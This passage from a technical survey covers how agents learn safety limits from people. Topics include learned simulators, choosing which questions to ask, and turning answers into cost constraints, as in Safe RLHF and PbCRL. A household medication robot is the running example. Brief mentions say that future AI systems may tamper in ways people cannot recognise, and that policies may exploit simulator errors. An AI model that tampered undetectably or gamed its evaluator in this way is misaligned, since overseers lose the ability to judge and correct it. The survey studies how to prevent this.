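ReQueST needs enough safe exploration data to train its simulator. Almost anyone can walk around a virtual arena, so twenty people could share the work. Few people can fly a helicopter safely, and a simulator for aerobatics would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves, since ordinary flying doesn't show how the helicopter behaves during them.

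The method also relies to some extent on near-unsafe states, which are close to danger but still harmless, such as standing a step from the edge. People can visit these safely and mark them as bad. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing is wrong until the gripper opens and the cup can no longer be saved.

They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, or relying on the agent to stay close to behaviour that people rated highly, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. The second option fails when the danger is on the way to the goal, as the blocks were. Medicine resembles the cup more than the cliff, because a tablet is harmless in the robot's gripper but can harm the woman once she swallows it.

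Finally, people must be able to recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider set of states around it. In Car Racing they mostly could. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave two people 600 pairs of clips, and in 325 of those pairs at least one clip showed the car in an unsafe state. Where both people answered, they disagreed on only 6 of these 325 pairs, or about 2%, compared with 23% of the pairs in which both cars stayed on the road.

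The disagreements still affected the boundary the agent learned. The second person treated most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them. The agent trained on the second person's answers drove close to the grass slightly more often, but never drove onto it in the tests. Wrong answers also did more harm when they were about pairs with an unsafe clip. The researchers' safest method lost only some performance when they deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs with no unsafe clip, but it broke down when they corrupted more than about 15% of the answers about pairs with one.

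Many dangers are harder to see than grass. A clip of the robot bringing the woman her tablet and a glass of water looks the same whether or not she has already taken today's dose. Someone judging the clip would need to know her medication history, which a sharper picture wouldn't show. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems may find methods of tampering that are harmful precisely because people can't recognise them. They conclude that asking people about clips will need support from scalable oversight, meaning techniques that help people supervise systems whose behaviour they can't evaluate unaided.

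### Robots in generated video

Simulators have improved a great deal since 2022. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) built a simulator by further training Veo 2, a video-generating model, on recordings of two-armed robots. Given an image from the robot's cameras and a planned sequence of movements, the simulator generates what the cameras would see next. The robot's policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds.

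The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. Human evaluators watched the generated episodes and scored each as a success or failure. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

The team also used an image editor to add new things to the scene. They tested four kinds of change: a different background, small toys as distractions, large toys as distractions, and an unfamiliar object to handle. For their best policy, the simulator's predicted success rates across these changes correlated with the real ones at 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only a few conditions.

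Editing makes it possible to create hypothetical cases without staging them. The team generated scenes containing hazards such as sharp objects or a person's hand, and looked for instructions whose danger would only become clear once the robot acted. The simulated robot touched the hand beside a red block when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. The team presents these as examples and doesn't report how often such predictions were right or how many dangers the simulator missed.

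ReQueST's simulator could only show the arena it had learned. With an editor, researchers could take a photograph of the woman's bedside table and add a second tablet, a visitor's pill box or a glass of wine. However, the evaluators in this study judged whether the robot had completed its task and weren't asked what they would accept, so their scores test the simulator's predictions.

### How well the clips match reality

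Several other groups have compared generated outcomes with a reference. In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) had a real robot sort cubes and stack bowls and blocks, and trained their simulator on both failed and successful attempts. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven policies in a simulator. *Compression Forcing* (2026) tested four policies at opening drawers. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a conventional robot simulator in place of reality. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text.

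| Study | Judge of the clips | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | People | Success rates differed by 12 percentage points on average, against 63 for an earlier simulator |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* | People | Reproduced a third of real successes; an earlier simulator reproduced none |
| *Compression Forcing* | People | Ranked the policies correctly; another simulator reversed two of them |
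| *DreamTrue* | People | Success rates differed by 7 percentage points on average, against 13 for a baseline |
| Quevedo and colleagues | Vision-language model | Preserved the ranking of policies, but struggled to simulate contact with objects |

For questions about danger, the direction of a simulator's errors matters as well as their size. In the Gemini Robotics and PiL-World tests, the simulators erred toward showing failures where the robot would succeed, which may make people too cautious. The opposite error, showing success where the robot would fail, can hide the danger altogether. In the *DreamTrue* tests, the baseline showed robots completing grasps that had actually failed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both of the simulators it compares tended to make tasks look easier than they were on real robots.

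*GigaWorld-1* (2026) states that a simulator should preserve both the ranking of policies and the risks observed in the real world, but its main measure is a correlation between success rates. That correlation could be high even if the simulator never showed the rare failure that injures someone.

It also depends on which policies the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that enters new states or exploits the simulator's errors. ReQueST could easily produce such behaviour when it searches for the highest predicted reward, so a simulator that matches reality well on ordinary behaviour may not do so on the cases it asks people about.

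### Crashes that the simulator leaves out

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures how often simulators fail to show a danger. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, partly because drivers usually resolve risky situations in time. A simulator trained on these recordings therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment mostly from cases that ended well.

The researchers took dashcam footage of 100 real accidents and gave two existing simulators, Vista and GEM, the view half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. People who inspected the generated videos found collisions in 9% of Vista's and 12% of GEM's. In the other videos, the car often slowed down or stopped despite its prescribed path, or the gap to the other vehicle never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle faded away. Anyone asked to judge such a clip would see acceptable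 driving.

The researchers trained their own simulator on a roughly equal mix of ordinary driving and accident videos, and gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. It showed a collision in 86% of the accident cases. It also wrongly showed a collision in 8% of similar-looking clips that had ended safely, compared with 2% for the other two simulators.

They then tested it on recordings from a real van, with a pedestrian dummy crossing the van's path on a cart. The simulator generated one future in which the van kept going and another in which it braked, and a formula selected one. Once the dummy had begun to cross, using the new simulator led to braking at all 30 decision points, while using Vista led to braking at only 30% of them. The new simulator's three mistakes were all to brake too early, just before the dummy began to cross. The driver's behaviour served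 as the correct answer, and nobody judged whether the outcomes were acceptable.

Training a simulator on videos of past accidents lets it model some dangers without the agent having to cause new accidents. Dashcams have recorded thousands of crashes, but there is probably no comparable collection of videos showing robots giving people the wrong medicine.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for training a simulator that doesn't need videos of failures. They altered the actions from successful recordings, for example by changing when the gripper closes, and had the simulator generate several possible outcomes. They then trained it to favour outcomes that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. But a plausible outcome may still be wrong, particularly when the harm happens inside someone's body.

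*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a simulator that generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target, even though its final training on a robot dataset used only successful demonstrations. These are ordinary mistakes, so they provide little evidence about whether the simulator can generate rarer and more harmful events.

### Replacing the person who watches

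People can only watch so many clips, so researchers increasingly use models to judge them. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less a high score indicates about how well the robot did. They also point out that judging a generated clip means asking both whether the robot succeeded in the clip and whether the real robot would have had the same outcome. A model given only the clip may answer the first question correctly and still miss an error in the simulation.

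Even the first question can be hard for a model. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of an automated judge on 48 recordings of real robots. Human labelers had marked half as successes and half as failures. The judge mistook six of the 24 failures for successes and made no other errors. Because the recordings were real, a simulator could not have caused these errors by leaving something out.

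## Which questions reveal most about where the boundary lies?

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so an agent that chooses its own has to work out which ones are worth asking. It can judge a question by its information gain or by its value of information. Information gain is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty, on average. Value of information is how much the answer should improve the agent's later actions, which ReQueST's acquisition functions roughly approximate. The agent may choose quite different questions depending on which measure it uses.

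### A limit in one of 64 places

Suppose the woman's family will let the household robot bring her evening tablet early, up to some limit. As far as the robot knows, the limit is equally likely to be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 64. The robot can ask, "Would it be all right to bring the tablet 33 minutes early?" If the family says yes, the limit is between 33 and 64 minutes. Otherwise, it is between 1 and 32.

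The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible places have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. For 64 equally likely places it comes to 6 bits. Either answer to the question about 33 minutes leaves 32 places, or 5 bits, so the question gains 1 bit, which is the most any yes-or-no question can gain. A question about 2 minutes would almost certainly get a yes, and it gains only 0.12 bits on average. If the robot halves the range each time and every answer is correct, it finds the limit in 6 questions.

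People make mistakes, though. If each answer independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, a robot that halves the range six times gets six correct answers only 38% of the time. It does better to give every possible location of the boundary a probability and rule none out. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of the locations that fit the answer by 0.85 and the probability of the others by 0.15, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. It asks next about the point that splits the total probability in half.

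If the person answers wrongly 15% of the time, even a perfectly placed question yields less than one bit about the boundary, because part of the uncertainty about the answer is whether the person will make a mistake. That part is the entropy of a 15% chance, or 0.61 bits, which leaves 0.39. Collecting 6 bits therefore takes roughly 16 questions, and somewhat more if the robot must be nearly certain. This assumes the errors are independent. If the daughter misreads "early" as "late" every time, asking her again won't help.

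### Stopping early on the safe side

The robot can obey the rule without finding the exact limit. Suppose the answers are reliable, and it learns that it may bring the tablet 33 minutes early but not 49. The limit could still be any of 16 values, from 33 to 48 minutes, but if the robot never brings the tablet more than 33 minutes early, it can't break the rule. This is at most 15 minutes stricter than the rule requires.

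The robot may need to know even less, such as only whether it can bring the tablet 20 minutes early. In that case, it should ask about 20 minutes. The answer provides 0.88 bits on average, slightly less than the question about 33, but it always tells the robot whether 20 minutes is acceptable. The question about 33 does so only if the answer is yes, which happens half the time. The question about 20 therefore has a higher value of information despite its lower information gain.

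The gap widens when answers are unreliable. Suppose the robot acts only when it is at least 99% sure it is within the limit, and keeps asking about 33 minutes.

| Times the family has said yes to 33 minutes | Probability that 33 is within the limit | Earliest the robot may bring the tablet | Expected gain from asking about 33 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 minute | 0.39 bits |
| 1 | 85% | 3 minutes | 0.21 bits |
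| 2 | 97% | 11 minutes | 0.05 bits |
| 3 | 99.5% | 33 minutes | – |

After two yeses, asking the same question a third time gains very little information. A new question about the middle of the remaining range would gain nearly eight times as much, so an agent that only needed information would ask that instead. But a third yes triples how early the robot may be, so an agent that needed permission would ask the same question again.

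### Questions a person can answer

A simple rule, called uncertainty sampling, is to ask about the case the agent is most uncertain about. This can lead to uninformative questions, because an answer can be hard to predict when the person doesn't know it either.

Researchers faced the problem of choosing questions in early work on teaching robots by comparison. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of simulated driving trajectories and asked which they preferred. Methods of this kind usually assume that a person scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The possible sets of weights form a space, and each answer makes some regions of it less plausible. The program composed the pair whose answer would, by its estimate, remove the most volume from that space. It learned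 faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't compose new ones.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. When there are two options, volume removal gives its highest score to any question where the robot assigns each answer a 50% chance. Showing someone the same clip twice meets that condition, since they can only pick at random. The rule works in practice because the search usually gets stuck on a decent question before it finds this useless one. Even so, it tends to produce nearly identical pairs. For example, if a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, it will ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

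Information gain avoids this. It can be written as

*H*(answer) − average of *H*(answer | weights)

which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have about their own answer. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. A pair that splits the possible weights in half, and about which anyone would have a firm opinion, scores 1 − 0 = 1. The 0.39 bits in the tablet example come from the same subtraction.

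In Bıyık and colleagues' study, 15 people compared clips from two simulations and 12 watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

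The robot can use the same formula to decide when to stop. If the burden of each question is measured on the same scale as information, the robot should keep asking until no question's expected information exceeds its burden. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for an agent trying to maximise information minus burden. The method relies on a model of how people choose, and if the model is wrong about which questions people find easy, the robot will pick the wrong questions.

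People often find it hard to judge cases right on a prohibition boundary. An agent that accounts for this will tend to ask about cases slightly to either side. This leaves some cases near the boundary unresolved, which does no harm if the agent avoids them.

### Counting only what changes the decision

Suppose the robot is choosing among three ways to help with the evening tablet. A spoken reminder is worth 5 points to the family, bringing the tablet is worth between 0 and 8, and leaving a note on the fridge is worth between 1 and 4. The robot could reduce its uncertainty by asking about the note, but no answer would change its choice, because the reminder is always better than the note.

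*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses minimax regret to find the questions that matter. For each plan, the agent works out the most it could lose compared with the best alternative, given what it doesn't know. It then prefers the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. If the robot gives the reminder, it could lose at most 3, which happens if bringing the tablet was worth 8. If it brings the tablet, it could lose at most 5, which happens if doing so was worth 0. With the note, it could lose 7. So the robot would give the reminder.

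Suppose the robot asks whether bringing the tablet is worth at least 4. If the answer is no, the reminder is certainly best and the worst loss falls to 0. If the answer is yes, the robot should bring the tablet, and the worst loss falls to 1. People are bad at putting numbers on their preferences, but the robot can rephrase such a question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Regan and Boutilier tested two ways of choosing questions on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. A program that knew the true rewards answered the questions. One method always halved the widest remaining range of possible values for a reward. The other gave more weight to rewards that affected either the current best plan or the plan that could outperform it by the most.

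The regret-based method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though 67.8% of the original uncertainty about rewards remained. Halving the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, so an agent can learn much less about what people want and still act better. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the regret-based method brought regret almost to zero within 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the possible combinations of situation and action.

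However, regret isn't quite the right measure for prohibitions, because it treats a harm and a missed benefit as interchangeable. If the robot estimates that crushing the tablet into the woman's soup is worth between 4 and 12, it may well do it without considering whether she has forbidden it.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh still used regret to choose questions, but no longer to decide what is allowed. Their agent knows what its actions do, but not which changes to the world its user minds. It classes each feature of the world as free to change, locked or unknown, and must treat unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

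In one example, a robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Two other routes require moving a box, which might contain something fragile, and opening a door. A slower route goes around the boxes but still requires opening the door. The building also has a third box and another door that no sensible route would involve.

The agent uses planning to find the features worth asking about. It works out the best route if everything unknown were allowed, then assumes it may not change the features that route would change, and plans again. It repeats this for the combinations of locked features that come up. A feature that none of these best routes changes is irrelevant, so the agent never asks about the third box. It also has no reason to ask about the other two boxes until it knows whether it may open the door.

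The agent may ask only one question, about a limited number of features. For each possible question, it calculates how much better another question could be under the least favorable assumption about the user's real preferences. It then asks the question for which this difference is smallest. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the method always found the best question by this standard. A greedy method that added features one at a time did nearly as well when the question covered very few features or almost all of them, but worse in between.

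Zhang and colleagues also describe a case where the robot can close the door behind it. The greedy method asks whether it may open the door and whether it may leave it open. Their method asks about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step and so asking to leave it open isn't worth a question.

A badly chosen question can't make this agent unsafe, because the agent's later actions depend on what the user has explicitly allowed. The choice only affects how much freedom the agent gains, so programmers can use crude shortcuts to choose the questions, as long as they don't use those shortcuts to decide what is permitted.

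### Finding any safe plan at all

That method assumes the agent already has one acceptable plan and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent has none and must find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, using as few questions as possible.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to the household robot. Suppose the robot has two plans for giving the woman her tablet. Both involve opening her medicine cabinet, which has a 50% chance of being allowed. One plan also involves waking her, and the other involves leaving the tablet by her bed. Each of those two actions has a 60% chance of being allowed.

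It is better for the robot to ask about the cabinet first, because a no rules out both plans. If the answer is yes, the robot asks about waking her, and about the bedside only if that answer is no. This takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average. An obvious alternative is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask about the part of it most likely to be allowed. Here that means starting with the question about waking her, which takes 2.24 questions on average.

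The cabinet question is good because the robot learns a lot from either answer. The best first question changes when permission is unlikely. If the cabinet has a 90% chance of being allowed and the other two acts only 10% each, there is probably no safe plan. The robot can establish this fastest by asking about those two acts first, which takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if it starts with the cabinet.

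Zhang and colleagues built two rules of thumb that weigh progress towards finding a plan against progress towards ruling all plans out. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, both rules needed almost as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule.

Both papers assume that the user answers correctly, that the agent and the user divide the world into the same features, and that permission for one feature gives no information about permission for another. The last assumption makes the robot ask unnecessary questions in a real home, where a family that forbids it to open one medicine box probably forbids it to open the others. The assumption of shared features is a bigger problem, because a robot that has no feature for whose tablet it is holding can't ask whether that matters.

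### Learning only the limits that matter

The agent can't just tick features off a list when acceptability is a matter of degree and answers are noisy. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that must choose one option, such as a way of driving, from a fixed set. The agent knows how much reward each option brings but not how objectionable it is, and options that are objectionable beyond a threshold are forbidden. Each query returns a noisy measurement of how objectionable one option is.

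The ACOL algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every option. An option is almost certainly allowed if its whole range is below the threshold, and almost certainly forbidden if its whole range is above it. The algorithm finds the best option it can already count as allowed and drops every option that would bring less reward. It asks questions only to learn about the remaining options, which might be forbidden but would bring more reward than any it can count as allowed. It stops when none remain.

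Suppose the robot knows it may bring the tablet at nine o'clock, and that this is worth 5 points. It isn't sure whether it may leave the tablet in the kitchen, which is worth 3, or whether it may bring it during dinner, which is worth 7. It should ask about dinner, because only that option is worth more than the one it already has. Uncertainty sampling might well ask about the kitchen instead.

Lindner and colleagues proved that ACOL finds the best permitted option with high probability, and that the number of queries any method needs depends on how close the tempting options are to the threshold. Other things being equal, halving an option's distance from the threshold quadruples the queries needed to classify it. In the worst case, ACOL needs as many queries as a method that spreads them to reduce uncertainty about every option, but it typically needs fewer. In a driving simulation, it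 needed far fewer than the alternatives they tried.

Lindner and colleagues let the algorithm try forbidden options while it is learning because the trials take place in a simulator. An agent that asks about hypothetical cases can try forbidden options too.

All these methods save questions by leaving most of the boundary unknown, which becomes a problem when the agent's job changes. A robot that has only asked about bringing tablets in the evening has no answers about injections. It can treat everything it hasn't asked about as forbidden, which is safe but means it has to start asking again, or it can guess from earlier answers and rely on a part of the boundary it deliberately chose not to learn. The case for questions that reduce uncertainty in general is stronger when nobody can predict the agent's future tasks.

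### Questions in ordinary language

The methods so far need a list of features, plans or options to score a question. A language model can produce questions without one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview participants for five minutes and then predict their decisions on new cases. In one version, the model made up specific cases for people to judge. In others, it asked yes-or-no questions about their general views or asked open questions. The 388 participants were divided among three subjects: which articles they would want to read, which email addresses a program should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

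The interviews were often more informative than the instructions participants wrote or the labels they gave to existing examples. Participants said that being interviewed took less effort than either, and that it raised considerations they hadn't thought of. That last finding matters most for prohibitions, because a list of dangers written in advance can miss a lot. For the bread question, however, the only comparison was with written instructions, because there was no existing set of examples to label.

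The researchers simply told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, and it chose these questions without calculating anything. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) added a calculation in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. Their program has a language model write several candidate questions and a sample of possible solutions that fit everything the user has said so far. The model works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one. The program then asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

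For the household robot, the solutions could be 20 rules about medicines that the family might hold. A question yields 1 bit of information if 10 of the rules imply yes and 10 imply no, but 0.29 bits if 19 imply yes and one implies no.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on the game of 20 Questions, limited to ten rounds and to animals, with another language model answering. Choosing each question by how it split the sampled animals led to better guesses than using the first question the model generated or having the model pick the best of five. Treating the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, because those were biased towards certain animals. The method also improved programs that models wrote from incomplete instructions, where each question was about what the program should do with a particular input.

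The improvement was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are now far behind the best, so current models may gain little from the extra step when asking about animals or code. The step might still be useful for prohibitions, since it records which rules the agent considered and which answers would eliminate them.

Choosing questions by how evenly they split the sampled rules ignores the stakes. If the tablet would kill her under just one of the 20 rules, a question that isolates that rule is probably worth more than one that splits the harmless rules evenly. And if the family's real rule isn't in the sample, nothing directs the program to ask a question that would reveal it.

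### When chosen questions do no better than random ones

Choosing questions carefully helps only if the agent's assumptions about the person are roughly right. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who broke those assumptions. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who both need a kidney, with each case described by 3 to 15 features. The researchers compared choosing pairs at random with choosing the pair closest to the learner's current dividing line, and with a Bayesian method that chose the pair with the highest information gain. They then measured how well the learner predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

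In some simulations, the person's preferences changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

The tablet example shows how this can happen. Suppose the family's limit is 50 minutes, and the robot hears yes to 33 and yes to 49. Then the woman has a bad reaction, and the family lowers the limit to 10. A robot that trusts the earlier answers keeps searching between 49 and 64, hears no every time, and concludes that 49 minutes is fine. Random questions would eventually land between 11 and 48, where a no would contradict the family's earlier answers.

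In another group of simulations, the learner modeled people as adding up weighted features, but some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, such as caring whether a patient is over 50 but not about their exact age. With few features, the chosen questions did about as well as random ones or worse. With many, the Bayesian method had a marginal advantage after 30 comparisons. This result is particularly relevant to prohibitions, which are often if-then rules ("never give her anything from someone else's box"). Chosen questions also lost most of their advantage when people relied heavily on features the learner couldn't see, or when the importance of many features depended on other features.

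The effect of noise depended on its source. Some simulated people had fixed preferences but made errors, mostly when two cases were close. The Bayesian method beat random questions even when these errors were frequent. Other simulated people had weights that varied between questions, as if their values shifted slightly. For them, choosing questions gave almost no advantage over asking random ones unless the variation was small. The 15% error rate in the tablet example is realistic, since Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which people departed from their usual answer to some repeated kidney cases 10–18% of the time. But we can't tell from that figure alone which kind of noise caused the departures.

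These simulations show what could go wrong, not how often it does. They also suggest some caution about results with real people. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features by importance before answering any questions, to encourage them to be consistent. Without this step, participants might have drifted more, and the advantage of well-chosen questions might have been smaller.

Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers, or letting the learner consider several kinds of model at once. Both remedies work best if the designers already know what sort of inconsistency to expect. A simpler precaution would be to include a few random questions among the chosen ones. If the agent predicts the answers to these much less accurately than it expected, its model of the boundary may be wrong, and it should go back to treating the unclear cases as forbidden.

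## How do answers become a limit that the agent obeys?

Answers restrain an agent only if its designers turn them into something that affects what it does. The same answers can restrain it firmly or hardly at all, depending on how the designers do this.

### Penalties and limits

ReQueST gives unsafe acts a low score and lets the agent maximise its total score. Suppose the household robot estimates that bringing the woman her tablet is 95% likely to be good, which scores +1, and 5% likely to be unsafe, which scores −10. The expected score is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45. Leaving the tablet alone scores 0, so the robot brings it. A rule against any act with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe would stop the robot.

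A bigger penalty would also rule out this act, but it would have to be at least 19, and at least 99 to rule out every act with a risk above 1%. If a good outcome were worth 10 instead of 1, the second figure would rise to 990. With a fixed penalty, a large enough reward outweighs the danger, whereas a limit on risk stays the same whatever the reward.

Limits also cause problems. A robot that takes a hundred independent 1% risks has a 63% chance of doing something unsafe at least once. If the woman may have missed a heart drug, every option could carry a risk above 1%, including leaving the tablet where it is. The designers then have to decide what the robot should do when the limit rules out every option. It might telephone her daughter, for example.

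In practice, many methods limit the average amount of harm and not the risk of each act. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form, where *r* is the reward, *c* is a cost that scores harm, and *d* is a threshold:

maximise the average of *r*, subject to the average of *c* ≤ *d*

Training then maximises the average of

*r* − μ(*c* − *d*)

The number μ is the agent's penalty per unit of cost. To meet the limit *d*, training raises μ while the average cost is above *d* and lowers it while the average is below. With a fixed penalty, the designers would have to accept whatever amount of harm resulted.

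A limit on average risk is much weaker than a rule about each act. Suppose bringing the tablet at once is worth 3 points and carries a 5% risk, while telephoning the daughter first is worth 1 point and carries no risk. If the average risk may not exceed 1%, the robot can bring the tablet at once on one evening in five, because 0.2 × 5% = 1%. A family that had forbidden the robot to bring the tablet without calling first would be unlikely to accept this.

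### What comparisons leave out

The costs have to come from people's answers, and comparisons are among the easiest answers to give. The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If act A has cost *c*_A and act B has cost *c*_B, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c*_B − *c*_A))

When the costs are equal, the probability is 50%. If B's cost is 1 higher than A's, it is 73%, and if B's cost is 3 higher, it is 95%. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

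This formula's predictions depend only on the differences between costs. Suppose telephoning the daughter has a cost of 0, bringing the tablet 1, and crushing it into the soup 3. Costs of 5, 6 and 8 have the same differences, so they predict the same choices. Yet a threshold of 4 allows all three acts under the first set of costs and none under the second. Collecting more comparisons can't show which set is right, because any answer would fit both equally well.

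The agent therefore needs some absolute judgements about what is unacceptable. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats such a judgement as a comparison with an imaginary borderline case whose cost is 0. The probability that a person calls an act with cost *c* unsafe is then 1 / (1 + e^−*c*). If the family calls bringing the tablet safe and crushing it unsafe, costs of −2, −1 and 1 fit their answers, while 5, 6 and 8 do not. These two labels don't determine where the boundary lies between the two acts.

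### Asking about harm separately

Safe RLHF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on people's preferences. In ordinary RLHF, people rank answers by overall quality. Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harm, because a thorough answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

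Crowdworkers first labelled each answer, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model. Separating the questions made the crowdworkers agree with one another more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

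Ideally, every answer the language model might give would have a cost of 0 or less. That is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so the researchers limited the average cost instead. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, then collected judgements and retrained it three times. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

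This is a large improvement, but about one answer in 40 was still harmful, on prompts that included deliberate attempts to provoke harm. The cost model trained on data from all three rounds also classified only about 86% of test answers correctly. The limit applies only during training. Once people use the model, nothing compares its answers with the threshold, and Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after it responds.

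*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates each answer.

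### How bad the bad cases are

Labels show which side of the boundary a case falls on, but not how far beyond it. This matters when the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose nine of a robot's runs have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which exceeds a limit of 0. A cost model that gave the tenth run a cost of 2 would still classify all ten runs correctly, but it would put the average at −0.7, so the robot would appear to be within the limit.

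Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this error is common because one accident often leads to others. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit the next, so a few runs have very high costs. The Bradley–Terry model tends to spread costs symmetrically, so it underestimates the costs of these runs.

The PbCRL method adds a margin called a dead zone. Training pushes the cost of every run labelled unsafe above this margin instead of just above 0. While the agent learns its task, the method also adjusts the margin so that the predicted share of unsafe runs moves towards the share in a fresh batch of labels.

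The researchers tested PbCRL on three simulated navigation tasks, in which each collision has a cost of 1. They compared it with an agent that learned costs the way Safe RLHF does and with one that was given the true costs.

| Task | Limit on average cost | Agent given the true costs | Safe RLHF's way of learning costs | PbCRL | Runs classified correctly, Safe RLHF's way / PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
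| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 85% / 87% |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 84% / 86% |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 82% / 80% |

In the button task, the older method classified slightly more runs correctly but exceeded the limit by about a quarter. Designers who checked only how often a cost model matched people's labels would have wrongly picked the older method. Doubling the margin made the agent too cautious.

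PbCRL also depended on new labels. When the researchers trained its cost model only on labels collected in advance, the agent in the goal task ended with an average cost of 22.7, above the limit. This was probably because the agent's behaviour changed as it learned, so the earlier labels covered less of what it did.

In the navigation and driving tests, a program that knew the true costs, not a person, supplied all 20,000 labels for each task, without mistakes. Only a small test on a language model used human judgements, which were stored labels from the Safe RLHF dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes error-free answers. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers could not provide these, since they agreed on safety only two-thirds of the time.

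The limits in these tasks also cap how often something happens on average, rather than forbidding it outright. A limit of 20 allows the robot an average of 20 collisions per run. That might suit a robot that bumps into soft furniture, but nobody would set an acceptable average number of double doses.

### Limits that nobody states

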